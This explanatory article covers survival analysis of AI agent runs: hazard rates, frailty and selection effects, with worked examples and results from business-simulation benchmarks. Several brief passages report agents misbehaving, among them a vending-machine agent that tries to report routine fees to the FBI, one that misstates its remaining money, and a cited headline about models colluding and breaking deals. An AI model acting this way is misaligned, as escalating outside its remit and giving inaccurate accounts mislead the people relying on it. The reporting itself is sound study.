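# Run-to-run differences and frailty effects in AI agent failure data

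## What does it mean for an AI agent's run to have a failure rate?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses an action, such as sending an email or running some code, receives the result and chooses again. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task or simulation, from the start until the agent fails, finishes or reaches a cut-off. Researchers have studied how long runs last using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that doctors use for how long patients live after a diagnosis and engineers use for how long machine parts last. When researchers pool many runs, the risk of failure often seems to fall over time. Each run may become more reliable as it proceeds, but the same pattern can appear when no run's own risk changes, if some runs are fragile from the start, fail early and drop out of the count.

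### Agents, runs and failures

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop in which a language model repeatedly calls tools. Most agents also have other parts, such as standing instructions, a memory and helper programs. Engineers call everything around the model the scaffold, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) defines the agent as the model and its scaffold together. By that definition, the same model with a different memory system is a different agent and may well have a different failure rate.

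In Vending-Bench, a typical long simulation, an agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email, sets prices and instructs a second agent to fill the machine. A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Newer models have replaced the ones Backlund and Petersson tested, and the simulations have grown. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of vending businesses, lists online shops, a supermarket and a second Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year.

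Statistics cannot settle when such a run has failed. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, leaves the definition of failure to the engineer and the customer. One way is to count a run as failed when the agent goes bankrupt, but that can happen very late. An agent that bought nothing could pay the fee out of its $500 for 250 days, which is longer than the 222 days that the longest-lasting of the main models reached. So Backlund and Petersson also count the days until sales stop.

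Failure has to mean that sales stop for good, because some runs recover. In one run, the agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, announced at message 245 that its business had failed. Hundreds of useless messages followed, but some time after message 1,081 it had the machine restocked and made sales again. NIST also reserves the term hazard rate for the first failures of systems that are not repaired, and uses a different measure for those that are repaired and returned to use. A run that derails and recovers is similar to a repaired system. If only the final stop counts, each run fails at most once and the usual mathematics applies. However, the analyst can identify the final stop only in hindsight. When a run ends three days after its last sale, nobody can tell whether the business had failed or was waiting for a delivery.

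### The survival curve and the hazard

Suppose 1,000 runs start together, 100 fail in the first ten days, and 45 more fail in the next ten. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of runs that have not failed by time t. Here it is 0.9 on day 10 and 0.855 on day 20.

The hazard, h(t), is the chance that a run fails in the next small interval, given that it has not failed yet. Over the first ten days, 100 of 1,000 runs fail, so that chance is 10%. Over the next ten, 45 of the remaining 900 fail, so it is 5%. Strictly, the hazard is a rate per unit of time, which NIST compares to a speedometer reading at one instant.

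Adding up the hazard over all the moments from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t). One formula links it to the survival curve:

S(t) = exp(−H(t)), or equivalently H(t) = −ln S(t)

In the example, the cumulative hazard H(t) is 0.105 on day 10 and 0.157 on day 20, so the second ten days add about half as much as the first ten. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, suggest thinking of H(t) as the number of failures one would expect by time t if the same unit could fail repeatedly. One can calculate the survival curve from the hazard at every moment, and vice versa.

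Real studies end before every run has failed. Statisticians call a run that is still going at the cut-off *right-censored*. Its failure time is unknown but must be later than the cut-off. In Vending-Bench, the one human participant played for five hours. The results table gives 67 "days until sales stop" for this person, but sales lasted the whole session, so the failure time is at least 67 days. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which keeps a censored run in the denominator until its cut-off and then removes it.

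Clark and colleagues warn that this works only if the cut-off carries no information about what would have happened next. A cap on messages could break that condition. An agent that sends many messages per simulated day reaches the cap on an earlier day, so if the busiest runs are also the least likely to fail, the cap removes them from the count first.

### Constant, falling and rising hazards

The simplest case is a constant hazard. At 1% a day, 99% of the remaining runs survive each day, so S(t) = 0.99^t, with t in days. About 80% of the runs are left after 22 days, half after 69 days (the half-life), a quarter after 138 days and 2.6% after a year. A run that has already lasted 200 days has the same even chance of lasting another 69 days as a run that started this morning. Only the exponential curve has this property, which mathematicians call memorylessness.

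Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard as a rough model of AI agents and gave a reason it might hold. If a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and each step has the same independent chance of failing, then the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. But Ord also remarks that it would be odd for an agent that reasons to be at the same risk after a long stretch of good work as at the beginning.

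To let the hazard rise or fall, the usual choice is a Weibull curve, which needs just one more number:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k, the *Weibull shape*, determines whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant over time. Each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1), so the hazard stays constant when k = 1, drops to 71% of its earlier value when k = 0.5 and doubles when k = 2. Clark and colleagues give medical examples of all three patterns: a constant hazard for healthy people, a falling one for patients recovering from surgery and a rising one for patients with leukaemia.

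The shape matters a great deal even when the half-life stays the same. All three curves below have a half-life of 69 days.

| Weibull shape | Hazard | Runs left on day 7 | Day 69 | Day 138 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | falling | 80% | 50% | 38% | 20% |
| k = 1 | constant | 93% | 50% | 25% | 2.6% |
| k = 2 | rising | 99% | 50% | 6% | almost none |

With the falling hazard, a fifth of the runs fail within a week and a fifth are still going after a year, and neither figure can be worked out from the half-life alone.

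The shape fitted to a pool of many runs may differ from the shape of any single run's hazard, so κ denotes the shape fitted to pooled data and k denotes the shape for a single unit. The other common choice is the log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/t₅₀)^β), which equals one half at t₅₀. Its hazard falls throughout if β is at most 1 and rises before falling if β is larger.

### Timed runs and pass-or-fail results

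Evidence about agents' failure rates comes in two forms, and they do not measure time in the same way.

In a timed run, somebody records when the failure happened. Vending-Bench is of this kind. So is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which follows each agent for up to 20 steps and records the first step at which it makes a "claim", an action that ends its episode. Agents that never make one count as censored at step 20. The analysis then uses Kaplan–Meier curves and a model of the hazard at each step. (The event there is a choice and not a breakdown, but the mathematics does not care.)

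The analyst of timed runs still has to choose a unit of time. In a simulation, this can be messages or simulated days, and an agent may use many messages on one day and hardly any on another. In Vending-Bench, OpenAI's o3-mini had stretches in which it only waited for the next day. If an agent's hazard per message is constant but it sends fewer and fewer messages per simulated day, its hazard per day will fall without the agent becoming more reliable per action.

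Pass-or-fail results do not include failure times. Researchers give an agent many tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human needs for each, and record only whether the agent completed them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published the best-known data of this kind. According to Zhao, one of its releases covers 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. Plotting the share of tasks completed against human time gives a success curve that looks much like a survival curve, and analysts have fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves to it.

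The time axis, though, is human working time. An hour in Ord's half-life means a task that takes a person an hour, however long the agent spends on it. Each point on the curve also comes from different tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80% of ten-minute tasks and 60% of hour-long ones. We can read the difference as risk that builds up after the tenth minute only if we assume that the first ten minutes' worth of an hour-long task is as hard as a ten-minute task on its own. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and points out that such data never contain the same task at two lengths. Timed runs do not need the assumption, because each run passes through its own early stages before it reaches the later ones.

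### Frailty

Units can differ at several levels. Some agents are better than others, but the analyst normally knows which agent produced each run and can draw a separate curve for each agent. Differences between tasks are harder to handle, since even if two tasks each take a person an hour, one may be easy for an agent and the other nearly hopeless. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can also differ, because language models usually generate text partly at random. In one run, the agent might save a mistaken note about a delivery to its memory on the third day, causing problems for months, while in another run it never makes that mistake.

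*Frailty* is the statistician's word for differences like these when nobody has measured them. Balan and Putter (2020), in *A tutorial on frailty models*, define it as an unobserved multiplier on a unit's hazard:

hazard of a unit with frailty Z = Z × h₀(t)

All runs share the baseline hazard h₀(t), but each run has its own fixed frailty Z, which multiplies that baseline. A higher Z means a more fragile run. If the baseline is 1% a day, a run with a frailty of 3 has a hazard of 3% a day and a half-life of about 23 days. A run with a frailty of 0.5 has a hazard of 0.5% a day and a half-life of about 138 days.

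Frailty can belong to a single unit or to a whole group. Task-level frailty is the same for every run of a task, and in Zhao's model it amounts to the task's difficulty for the agent. Run-level frailty differs between runs of the same agent on the same task. Which one matters depends largely on the data. A collection of different tasks will almost certainly have task-level frailty. In a simulation where every run begins with the same machine and the same $500, the task never changes, so any frailty must be at the run level.

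Failure times can vary widely even when every run has the same constant hazard. If that hazard is 1% a day, a quarter of runs will fail within about 29 days, and another quarter will last more than 138. Widely scattered failure times are therefore not enough to show frailty, which requires some runs to have had a persistently higher hazard than others before they failed.

The *pooled hazard* is the hazard that an analyst computes from many runs together without regard to how they differ, like the 10% and 5% in the example of the 1,000 runs. Balan and Putter show that at any moment it equals the baseline hazard multiplied by the average frailty of the runs still going. The drop from 10% to 5% could therefore mean that the baseline halved, so that every surviving run became safer. It could also mean that the baseline stayed the same and only the mix of surviving runs changed, halving their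 average frailty, or that both fell somewhat. Balan and Putter conclude that with one failure time per run and no other information, it is impossible to tell whether frailty is present at all without strong assumptions about the form of the baseline.

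## How can runs with constant hazards produce a falling pooled hazard?

When fragile runs fail first, the pooled hazard falls even if each run's own hazard stays constant. How fast it falls depends on how much the runs differ. The simplest case has two kinds of runs.

### Two kinds of run

Take 1,000 runs. Half are fragile, with a hazard of 0.10 per day, and half are robust, with a hazard of 0.01 per day. Neither hazard ever changes. (These are continuous rates, so a fragile run survives any given day with probability e^(−0.1), which is 90.5% and not exactly 90%.) The survival curve of the whole pool is the average of two exponential curves:

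S(t) = ½ exp(−0.10t) + ½ exp(−0.01t)

At the start, the pooled hazard is the average of the two rates, 0.055, and ten out of every eleven failures come from the fragile half. By day 10, 184 fragile runs and 452 robust runs remain. Robust runs now make up 71% of the survivors, so the pooled hazard has fallen to 0.71 × 0.01 + 0.29 × 0.10 = 0.036.

| Day | Fragile runs left | Robust runs left | Robust share of survivors | Pooled hazard per day |
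|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 184 | 452 | 71% | 0.036 |
| 30 | 25 | 370 | 94% | 0.016 |
| 60 | 1 | 274 | 99.6% | 0.010 |

The pooled hazard drops by about four fifths in two months. After that it barely changes, because hardly any fragile runs remain.

An analyst who didn't know the pool contained two kinds of run might fit a single Weibull curve to it. The curve that matches the true survival rates at days 10 and 60 has a shape of κ = 0.58, which looks like a strongly falling hazard, although every run in the pool has a constant hazard (k = 1). The curve also predicts that 2.5% of runs last a year, when the true figure is 1.3%.

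The pooled hazard is still correct, in that a run picked at random from those going on day 30 has about a 1.6% chance of failing over the next day. But each run's own hazard is either 10% or 1%, and surviving for 30 days is good evidence that a run is one of the robust ones.

### Why the slope is minus the variance

The same argument works for any number of types. Let type i have the constant hazard λᵢ and make up a share πᵢ of the runs at the start. Its share of the survivors at time t is

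pᵢ(t) = πᵢ exp(−λᵢt) / S(t)

Type i produces failures at the rate λᵢπᵢ exp(−λᵢt). Adding these rates over all types and dividing by S(t), the share of runs still at risk, gives the pooled hazard:

h(t) = Σ pᵢ(t) λᵢ

So the pooled hazard is the average hazard among the survivors. To find its slope, we need to know how the shares move, and differentiating pᵢ(t) gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (h − λᵢ)

A type gains ground whenever its hazard is below the current average. Since the λᵢ themselves are constant, the pooled hazard can only change through the shares:

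dh/dt = Σ λᵢ pᵢ (h − λᵢ) = h² − Σ pᵢλᵢ² = −Var(λ)

The last step holds because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. In the example, both hazards start 0.045 away from their average, so the variance is 0.045², or about 0.002, and the pooled hazard falls from 0.055 to 0.053 over the first day. A variance is never negative, so the pooled hazard can never rise if each run's hazard is constant. It stays level only if all the survivors have the same hazard.

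If the individual hazards also change with time, one more term appears:

slope of the pooled hazard = average slope of the survivors' own hazards − variance of the survivors' hazards

Vaupel and Missov (2014) give a short proof in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, a review of such formulas for demographers. Lesniewski (2026), in *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models*, derives the same identity for pools of home loans, where "failure" means early repayment. The borrowers most eager to refinance leave first, so repayments slow even if nobody's inclination changes. Lesniewski also relates the identity to the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a population's average trait into selection and change within lines of descent. For AI agents, the identity's first term is the within-run change and the second is the selection effect,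 and a pooled hazard shows only the difference between them.

Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 article, examined the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets. The failure rate seemed to fall when the data were pooled over the fleet, but each aircraft had a constant hazard, and the rates differed from one aircraft to another. Proschan explained the pattern with a theorem that follows directly from the identity above: if no component of a mixture has a rising hazard, neither does the mixture. Proschan added that falling failure rates in other fields might well have the same cause.

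Proschan could draw this conclusion because each air-conditioning system failed many times, which let him work out a separate failure distribution for every aircraft. An agent run that ends at its first failure gives only one failure time.

### Gamma frailty

Real units rarely fall into just two kinds. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) built life tables for people who differ in their endowment for longevity. They assumed that frailty varies continuously and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. They concluded that standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age, because the frailest people tend to die before reaching the older age groups.

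Let the frailty Z have mean 1 and variance σ², and let the baseline hazard be a constant λ. A run with frailty Z survives to time t with probability exp(−Zλt). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives

S(t) = (1 + σ²λt)^(−1/σ²)

h(t) = λ / (1 + σ²λt)

The pooled hazard starts at λ, falls to half that value at t = 1/(σ²λ), and keeps falling towards zero. As σ² shrinks towards zero, the survival curve approaches an exponential. When σ² = 1, it is S(t) = 1/(1 + λt), the log-logistic curve with β = 1.

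Setting λ = 0.055 and σ² = 0.67 gives the gamma pool the same initial average hazard and variance as the two-type pool, so the two pooled hazards start at the same height with the same slope. By day 60 the hazard is 0.017 in the gamma pool and 0.010 in the two-type pool. The two-type pool's hazard can never fall below 0.01, the hazard of its robust runs, but the gamma pool's can keep falling toward zero because some of its runs have frailties arbitrarily close to zero. The gamma pool's hazard drops below the two-type pool's around day 122 and reaches 0.004 after a year. The variance of frailty is therefore enough to predict the early decline but not the late one, which depends on how many very robust runs there are.

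The gamma family is popular mainly because it keeps the algebra simple. The survivors' frailty is also gamma-distributed, with the same relative spread as at the start. A better reason to use it is that, as Vaupel and Missov note, the survivors' frailty approaches a gamma distribution as the pool empties for a wide class of starting distributions, though not for the two-type pool.

Frailty also distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose that at every level of frailty, agent B has twice the hazard of agent A, and σ² = 1 for both. B's pooled hazard starts at twice A's. If A's baseline hazard is 1% a day, the ratio falls to 1.33 by day 100 and 1.11 by day 400, because B has lost more of its fragile runs. The gap in risk seems to shrink, but B's runs remain twice as risky as A's runs of the same frailty. If B's runs also vary more in frailty than A's, the formulas in Vaupel and Missov imply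 that B's pooled hazard eventually drops below A's.

### When every run's own hazard rises

Selection can even hide wear. Give each run a Weibull baseline with k = 2, so that its own hazard climbs in a straight line, and keep the gamma frailty. The baseline cumulative hazard is now (t/s)² instead of λt, and the pooled hazard becomes

h(t) = 2t / (s² + σ²t²)

The pooled hazard rises until t = s/σ and falls after that. The table uses s = 50 days and σ² = 1.

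| Day | Hazard of a run with Z = 1 | Runs left | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 80% | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 50% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 20% | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.160 | 6% | 0.009 |

Between day 50 and day 200, every surviving run becomes four times as likely to fail on a given day, while the pooled hazard drops by more than half. By day 200 the average frailty of the survivors is only 0.06. The survival curve here is exactly log-logistic with β = 2, so a log-logistic fit to pooled data is compatible with a hazard that keeps rising in every run.

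This requires large differences between runs, though. The share of runs surviving at the peak is 2^(−1/σ²), which is half when σ² = 1, about 6% when σ² = 0.25 and 0.1% when σ² = 0.1. With modest frailty, the decline would start only after almost every run had failed, and too few would remain for anyone to measure it.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects examples of this sort using just two groups. In one, released prisoners reoffend at a rate that falls with time. Vaupel and Yashin suggest this could happen if some prisoners were reformed and others incorrigible, with a constant hazard in each group. Similarly, tooth decay may slow with age because the vulnerable surfaces decay first. In another example, both groups' hazards rise exponentially with age, one twice as steeply as the other. With their numbers, the pooled hazard rises to about 0.06 near age 40, falls to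 about 0.013 by age 48 as the last of the frailer group die, and then rises again.

The pooled decline need not be permanent. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) studies a mixture of two components, one with a constant hazard and one with a hazard that starts at zero and rises. For every value of its parameter, the pooled hazard falls at first and eventually rises. The identity explains the initial fall, because near time zero the rising hazard is still almost flat, so the average slope is close to zero, while the two components' hazards already differ.

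### Which curves can constant hazards produce?

Bernstein's theorem (1928) gives the exact condition under which constant hazards could have produced a falling pooled hazard. A survival curve is a mixture of exponential curves exp(−λt) if and only if it is *completely monotone*, meaning that its derivatives alternate in sign: the first is never positive, the second never negative, the third never positive, and so on.

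Each differentiation of exp(−λt) brings down another factor of −λ, so the successive derivatives alternate in sign, and averaging many such curves preserves this pattern. The converse is harder to prove. The theorem establishes that every curve with this property is such an average, and that only one distribution of hazards produces it.

Mixing runs with constant hazards can produce all the usual falling-hazard curves. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes that a Weibull curve with a falling hazard is completely monotone and is therefore a mixture of exponentials. The log-logistic with β at most 1 is also such a mixture. So a good Weibull fit with κ = 0.6 cannot show that any single run's hazard fell, and the same limit applies to proofs about agents' success curves.

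The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mixture exists, and the mixture may have to be extreme. The Weibull curve with κ = 0.5 and a half-life of 69 days is an example, because the distribution of hazards has an explicit formula for this shape. If every run had a constant hazard, the median run would have a hazard of about 0.8% a day, the most robust tenth would be below 0.13%, and the most fragile tenth would be above 22%, which is about 170 times the lower cut-off. Perhaps runs of different tasks differ that much. Saying the same of runs of one agent on one task would be a strong claim, and it would need measurements to support it.

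If the pooled hazard rises anywhere, or stays flat for ten days and then drops, the individual hazards cannot all have been constant. If they were constant, the pooled hazard could stay flat only while all the surviving runs had the same hazard, and no differences could appear among them later to make it drop. In a small sample, however, a flat stretch is hard to tell from a gentle decline.

A mixture may also include runs with a hazard of zero, which never fail. If half the runs fail at 10% a day and the other half never do, then

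S(t) = ½ + ½ exp(−0.10t)

The survival curve levels off at 50%, and the pooled hazard falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.027 on day 10, 0.005 on day 30 and practically zero on day 60. Even a small immune group can make the pooled hazard fall. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 5% of the population is immune and the other 95% has a steadily rising hazard. The pooled hazard peaks at about 0.064 near age 44 and drops to 0.01 by age 75, when nearly everyone left is immune. Divorce rates also rise and then fall with the length of a marriage, and Vaupel and Yashin argue that this need not mean that marriages are most at risk after a few years.

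In practice, it is hard to establish that a run will never fail. If runs have a hazard of 0.01% a day, fewer than 4% of them would fail in a simulated year, and a study with ten such runs would most likely record no failures. Vaupel and Yashin also allow that a low-risk group produces much the same pattern as an immune one.

### How much selection explains in disk drives

Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, applied these ideas to the records of Backblaze, a data-storage company. The records cover 504,624 drives of 99 models, with 31,881 failures. Drives are often said to suffer "infant mortality", a high failure rate that declines after the first weeks or months. Amer and Long cite Proschan's theorem as one reason a mixed fleet would show this pattern.

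They gave each drive model its own gamma-distributed multiplier, a frailty shared by all drives of that model. Compared with a single constant hazard for the whole fleet, these multipliers raised the log-likelihood by about 8,800, where each unit means the data are e times as probable. Letting the baseline hazard follow a Weibull curve then added only about 430. Among well-observed drive models, the multipliers ranged from 0.07 to 6.9. The frailty variance, relative to the squared mean, was 1.89, and it was still 0.76 after they allowed for manufacturer, capacity and other known attributes. Frailty variances near 1, as in the examples above, are therefore realistic for groups of manufactured goods.

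Yet mixing between drive models did not account for the early decline. Amer and Long describe the hazard as the sum of an early-life part and a wear-out part, each with its own Weibull shape. The early part had a shape of 0.23 when fitted to the pooled fleet. It had a shape of 0.28 when the models were separated, on a slightly different set of drives, so the hazard still fell steeply. Either individual drives become safer in their first weeks, or drives of the same model differ, for instance because some leave the factory with a hidden defect. A multiplier shared by a whole model cannot capture differences within that model, and each drive has at most one recorded failure, with no cause given. Tasks and runs raise the same difficulty, since run-level frailty may remain after an analyst removes all task-level frailty.

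### How long the differences have to last

The argument so far assumes that a run's frailty stays the same throughout the run. Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis*, explicitly requires whatever generates an individual's hazard to be stable over the period of observation, and notes that classical survival models assume this tacitly. The assumption may easily be false for AI agents, because much of the random variation in what a language model writes may not affect the next step.

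If each run in the two-type example instead draws a new hazard every morning, 10% or 1% with equal chances, regardless of its earlier draws, then surviving to day 30 is unrelated to the draw on day 31. The survivors have the same mix of hazards as the original pool, so the pooled daily hazard stays at 0.054. Only 4% of the runs reach day 60, compared with 28% when the differences are permanent. Both pools start with the same mix of hazards, but only permanent differences produce a selection effect.

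Temporary differences between runs also lower the pooled hazard, but by less than permanent ones. If each run's hazard is redrawn at random moments, once every ten days on average, the pooled hazard falls from 0.055 and settles at about 0.038. Selection keeps removing fragile runs, but some robust runs become fragile and replace them.

The pooled hazard also depends on when the differences arise. Suppose that all runs start out sound, with a hazard of 1% a day. Sound runs go wrong at a rate of 2% a day, say by saving a false note to memory, and their hazard then rises permanently to 10% a day. This frailty is lasting, but the pooled hazard rises from 1% a day towards 3%. Vaupel and Yashin give the general result, which they credit to work with Petrovski: if the rate at which sound units go wrong is less than the difference between the two hazards, the pooled hazard approaches the sound hazard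 plus that rate. This limit doesn't depend on the damaged units' hazard. For false notes to make the pooled hazard fall, agents would have to write most of them early in the run, and the damage would have to persist long enough for the affected runs to fail before the rest.

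## How much do runs of the same agent differ in long business simulations?

Repeated runs of one agent in one simulation are useful for studying lasting differences between runs, because the agent and the task stay the same. The results vary greatly, but most published sets of three or five runs are too small to distinguish frailty from chance.

### Vending-Bench in 2025

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times in their vending-machine simulation and scored each run by its final net worth (cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock). Their results are for early models and are now out of date.

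| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Fewest units sold | Average days until sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 | 8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,217.93 against $844.05 for the one human player. Its worst run sold nothing and ended at $476, the opening $500 minus twelve daily fees. This seems to be its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. Only three of its five runs ended with more than $500. Gemini 1.5 Flash was even more uneven, with one run doing well and the other four failing within a few days without a sale.

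Backlund and Petersson read the message logs and found that the failures usually began the same way. After ordering stock, the agent gets an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it treats the goods as delivered and tells the second agent to fill the machine. If the goods haven't arrived yet, the second agent reports an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents started doing irrelevant things instead.

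In the shortest Sonnet run, the agent declared the business closed, and when it was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. In the worst o3-mini run, the agent began writing its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them, and made no valid tool call for about 1,300 messages. An agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money.

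Running out of memory does not seem to explain why agents broke down. A model sees only a limited stretch of recent text, its context window, which in this simulation held 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a full window caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped at around the time it filled. But the Sonnet runs kept selling for an average of 51 days after the window was full, and the Gemini 2.0 Pro runs stopped 86 days before it would have been. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse than agents with smaller ones.

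Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot be the whole explanation. The correlation is weak evidence because it compares nine averages, not individual runs. Input length also matters less for frailty, because runs of the same agent fill their windows at roughly the same stage, so a full window would mostly raise the hazard they all share.

### Simulations of 2026

Vending-Bench 2, the year-long version, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is the agent's final balance averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, the company behind both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. In a 2026 talk, Petersson ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third, with the newer Opus 4.8 much worse than its predecessor.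 In a test with competing agents, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These averages don't show whether an agent had five similar years or three good years and two collapses.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models three attempts at running a software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million, and the run ends if its cash falls below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. In all, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

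Chen and colleagues publish the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation of each model's three survival times. Together these figures pin down the individual runs, give or take a few days. GLM 5.1, for example, went bankrupt on days 1, 147 and 319, and Gemini 3 Flash on days 125, 136 and 150. Pooling all 16 models gives this picture:

| Days | Runs still going at the start | Bankruptcies | Share that went bankrupt |
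|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| 101–200 | 44 | 11 | 25% |
| 201–300 | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| 301–400 | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| 401–500 | 25 | 2 | 8% |

The pooled hazard rises and then falls. Four models went bankrupt in all three runs, and they account for 11 of the 15 bankruptcies in the first 200 days but only one of the ten after that. Singling out these four because they failed exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but at least part of the later decline is due to selection between models. Separate curves for each model would remove that selection effect, but not the effect of any differences between runs of the same model.

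*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each, starting with ¥100,000. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt, and four models accounted for all ten. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt twice, both times on day 17, while its other three runs finished with an average of about ¥1.2 million. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the best run typically ended with 2.8 times as much as the worst. Qwen3.7-Max's runs ranged from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790, a ratio of 57.

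*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides larger samples, with 24 company histories for each of nine agents. Eight companies compete in a simulated market for 500 days. Sixteen of the 216 companies went bankrupt, nine of them run by Doubao Seed 1.8. None of GPT-6 Astra's 24 companies went bankrupt, and all of them made a profit.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having each run a simulated coffee roasting company for 90 days, three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average, with a standard deviation of $3,541 (22% of the mean). GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369 on average, with a standard deviation of $773 (5%).

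The spread between runs has probably narrowed for the best agents. In the coffee and online-shop simulations, the top two models have standard deviations between 5% and 23% of their means, whereas the worst Sonnet run of 2025 ended with about a fifth of the Sonnet average. But these simulations differ in length, difficulty and starting capital, so the comparison doesn't establish a clear trend.

Some runs still end in bankruptcy, and how often depends heavily on the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol did not go bankrupt in any of its five years of online trading or with any of its 24 companies in CEO Arena, but it did in two of its three runs in CEO-Bench.

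### What would chance alone produce?

If five identical runs have a constant hazard and a mean life of 60 days, the first failure comes after 60/5 = 12 days on average, because a failure among five runs is five times as likely as a failure of any one run. The next takes another 60/4 = 15 days, and the remaining gaps are 20, 30 and 60 days. The expected failure times are therefore days 12, 27, 47, 77 and 137. The longest-lived run's expected life is about eleven times that of the shortest-lived, even though all the runs are equally fragile.

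If five Sonnet runs all had the same constant hazard and a mean life of 102 days, there would be a 59% chance that at least one failed within 18 days, so the early end of one Sonnet run is unremarkable.

The usual yardstick for this kind of spread is the *coefficient of variation*, or CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With a constant hazard λ, the mean life is 1/λ and the standard deviation is also 1/λ, so the CV is exactly 1. Now let each run have its own constant hazard, and therefore its own mean life M. The variance of the pooled lifetimes is then the scatter of lifetimes around each run's own mean, which averages E(M²), plus the scatter of those means, Var(M). Dividing the total by the squared mean gives

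CV² = 1 + 2 Var(M) / E(M)²

So if each run has a constant hazard but the hazard differs between runs, the CV is above 1. In the earlier pool of fragile and robust runs, which last 10 and 100 days on average, the CV is 1.53.

With five runs, however, the estimate is very noisy. Five runs with the same constant hazard will have a CV between about 0.44 and 1.4 nine times out of ten. Five runs drawn from the pool of fragile and robust runs, where the hazards differ tenfold, would have a CV above 1.4 only about a quarter of the time. Narrowing the 90% range for constant-hazard runs to within about 0.2 of 1 would take roughly a hundred runs.

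Run-to-run differences are harder to measure in real deployments, because there is usually only one of each. Andon Labs, for example, has AI agents managing a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Petersson calls this lack of repeat runs the "N = 1 problem", and his team has begun to branch simulated trials off a real deployment's saved history.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is the only model in Vending-Bench whose runs seem to differ by more than chance, and the evidence is weaker after accounting for the number of models tested. Its five runs averaged 15 days until sales stopped, or 75 days in total. Even if each of the four failed runs counts for four days, the good run accounts for 59 of the 75 days, or 79%. If all five runs had the same constant hazard, the chance that one would account for more than a share x of the total is 5(1 − x)⁴ when x is at least one half, which here is about 1%.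 Backlund and Petersson tested nine models, and the chance that at least one of nine would look this lopsided is about 9%.

A high CV would not prove that runs differ in frailty, because a hazard that falls over time within every run also raises the CV. If all runs share a Weibull hazard with k = 0.5, they are equally frail, but their lifetimes still have a CV of 2.2. A vending business could easily work this way, since each run has to get through its first order and first restocking, and an agent that has managed both may find the next round easier. Gemini 1.5 Flash's four early failures fit this explanation as well as they fit frailty.

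A low CV cannot rule out frailty either. In CEO-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash's three bankruptcy times have a CV of 0.07. Three runs with the same constant hazard would have a CV that low less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's CV is 0.17, and such runs would have a CV that low about 4% of the time.

The likely reason is that a company with $1 million usually takes a while to spend it, so the hazard of bankruptcy starts low and climbs. Vending-Bench had a similar cash limit. When Backlund and Petersson raised the daily fee from $2 to $5, every GPT-4o mini run ended before day 100, when an idle agent would have used up its $500.

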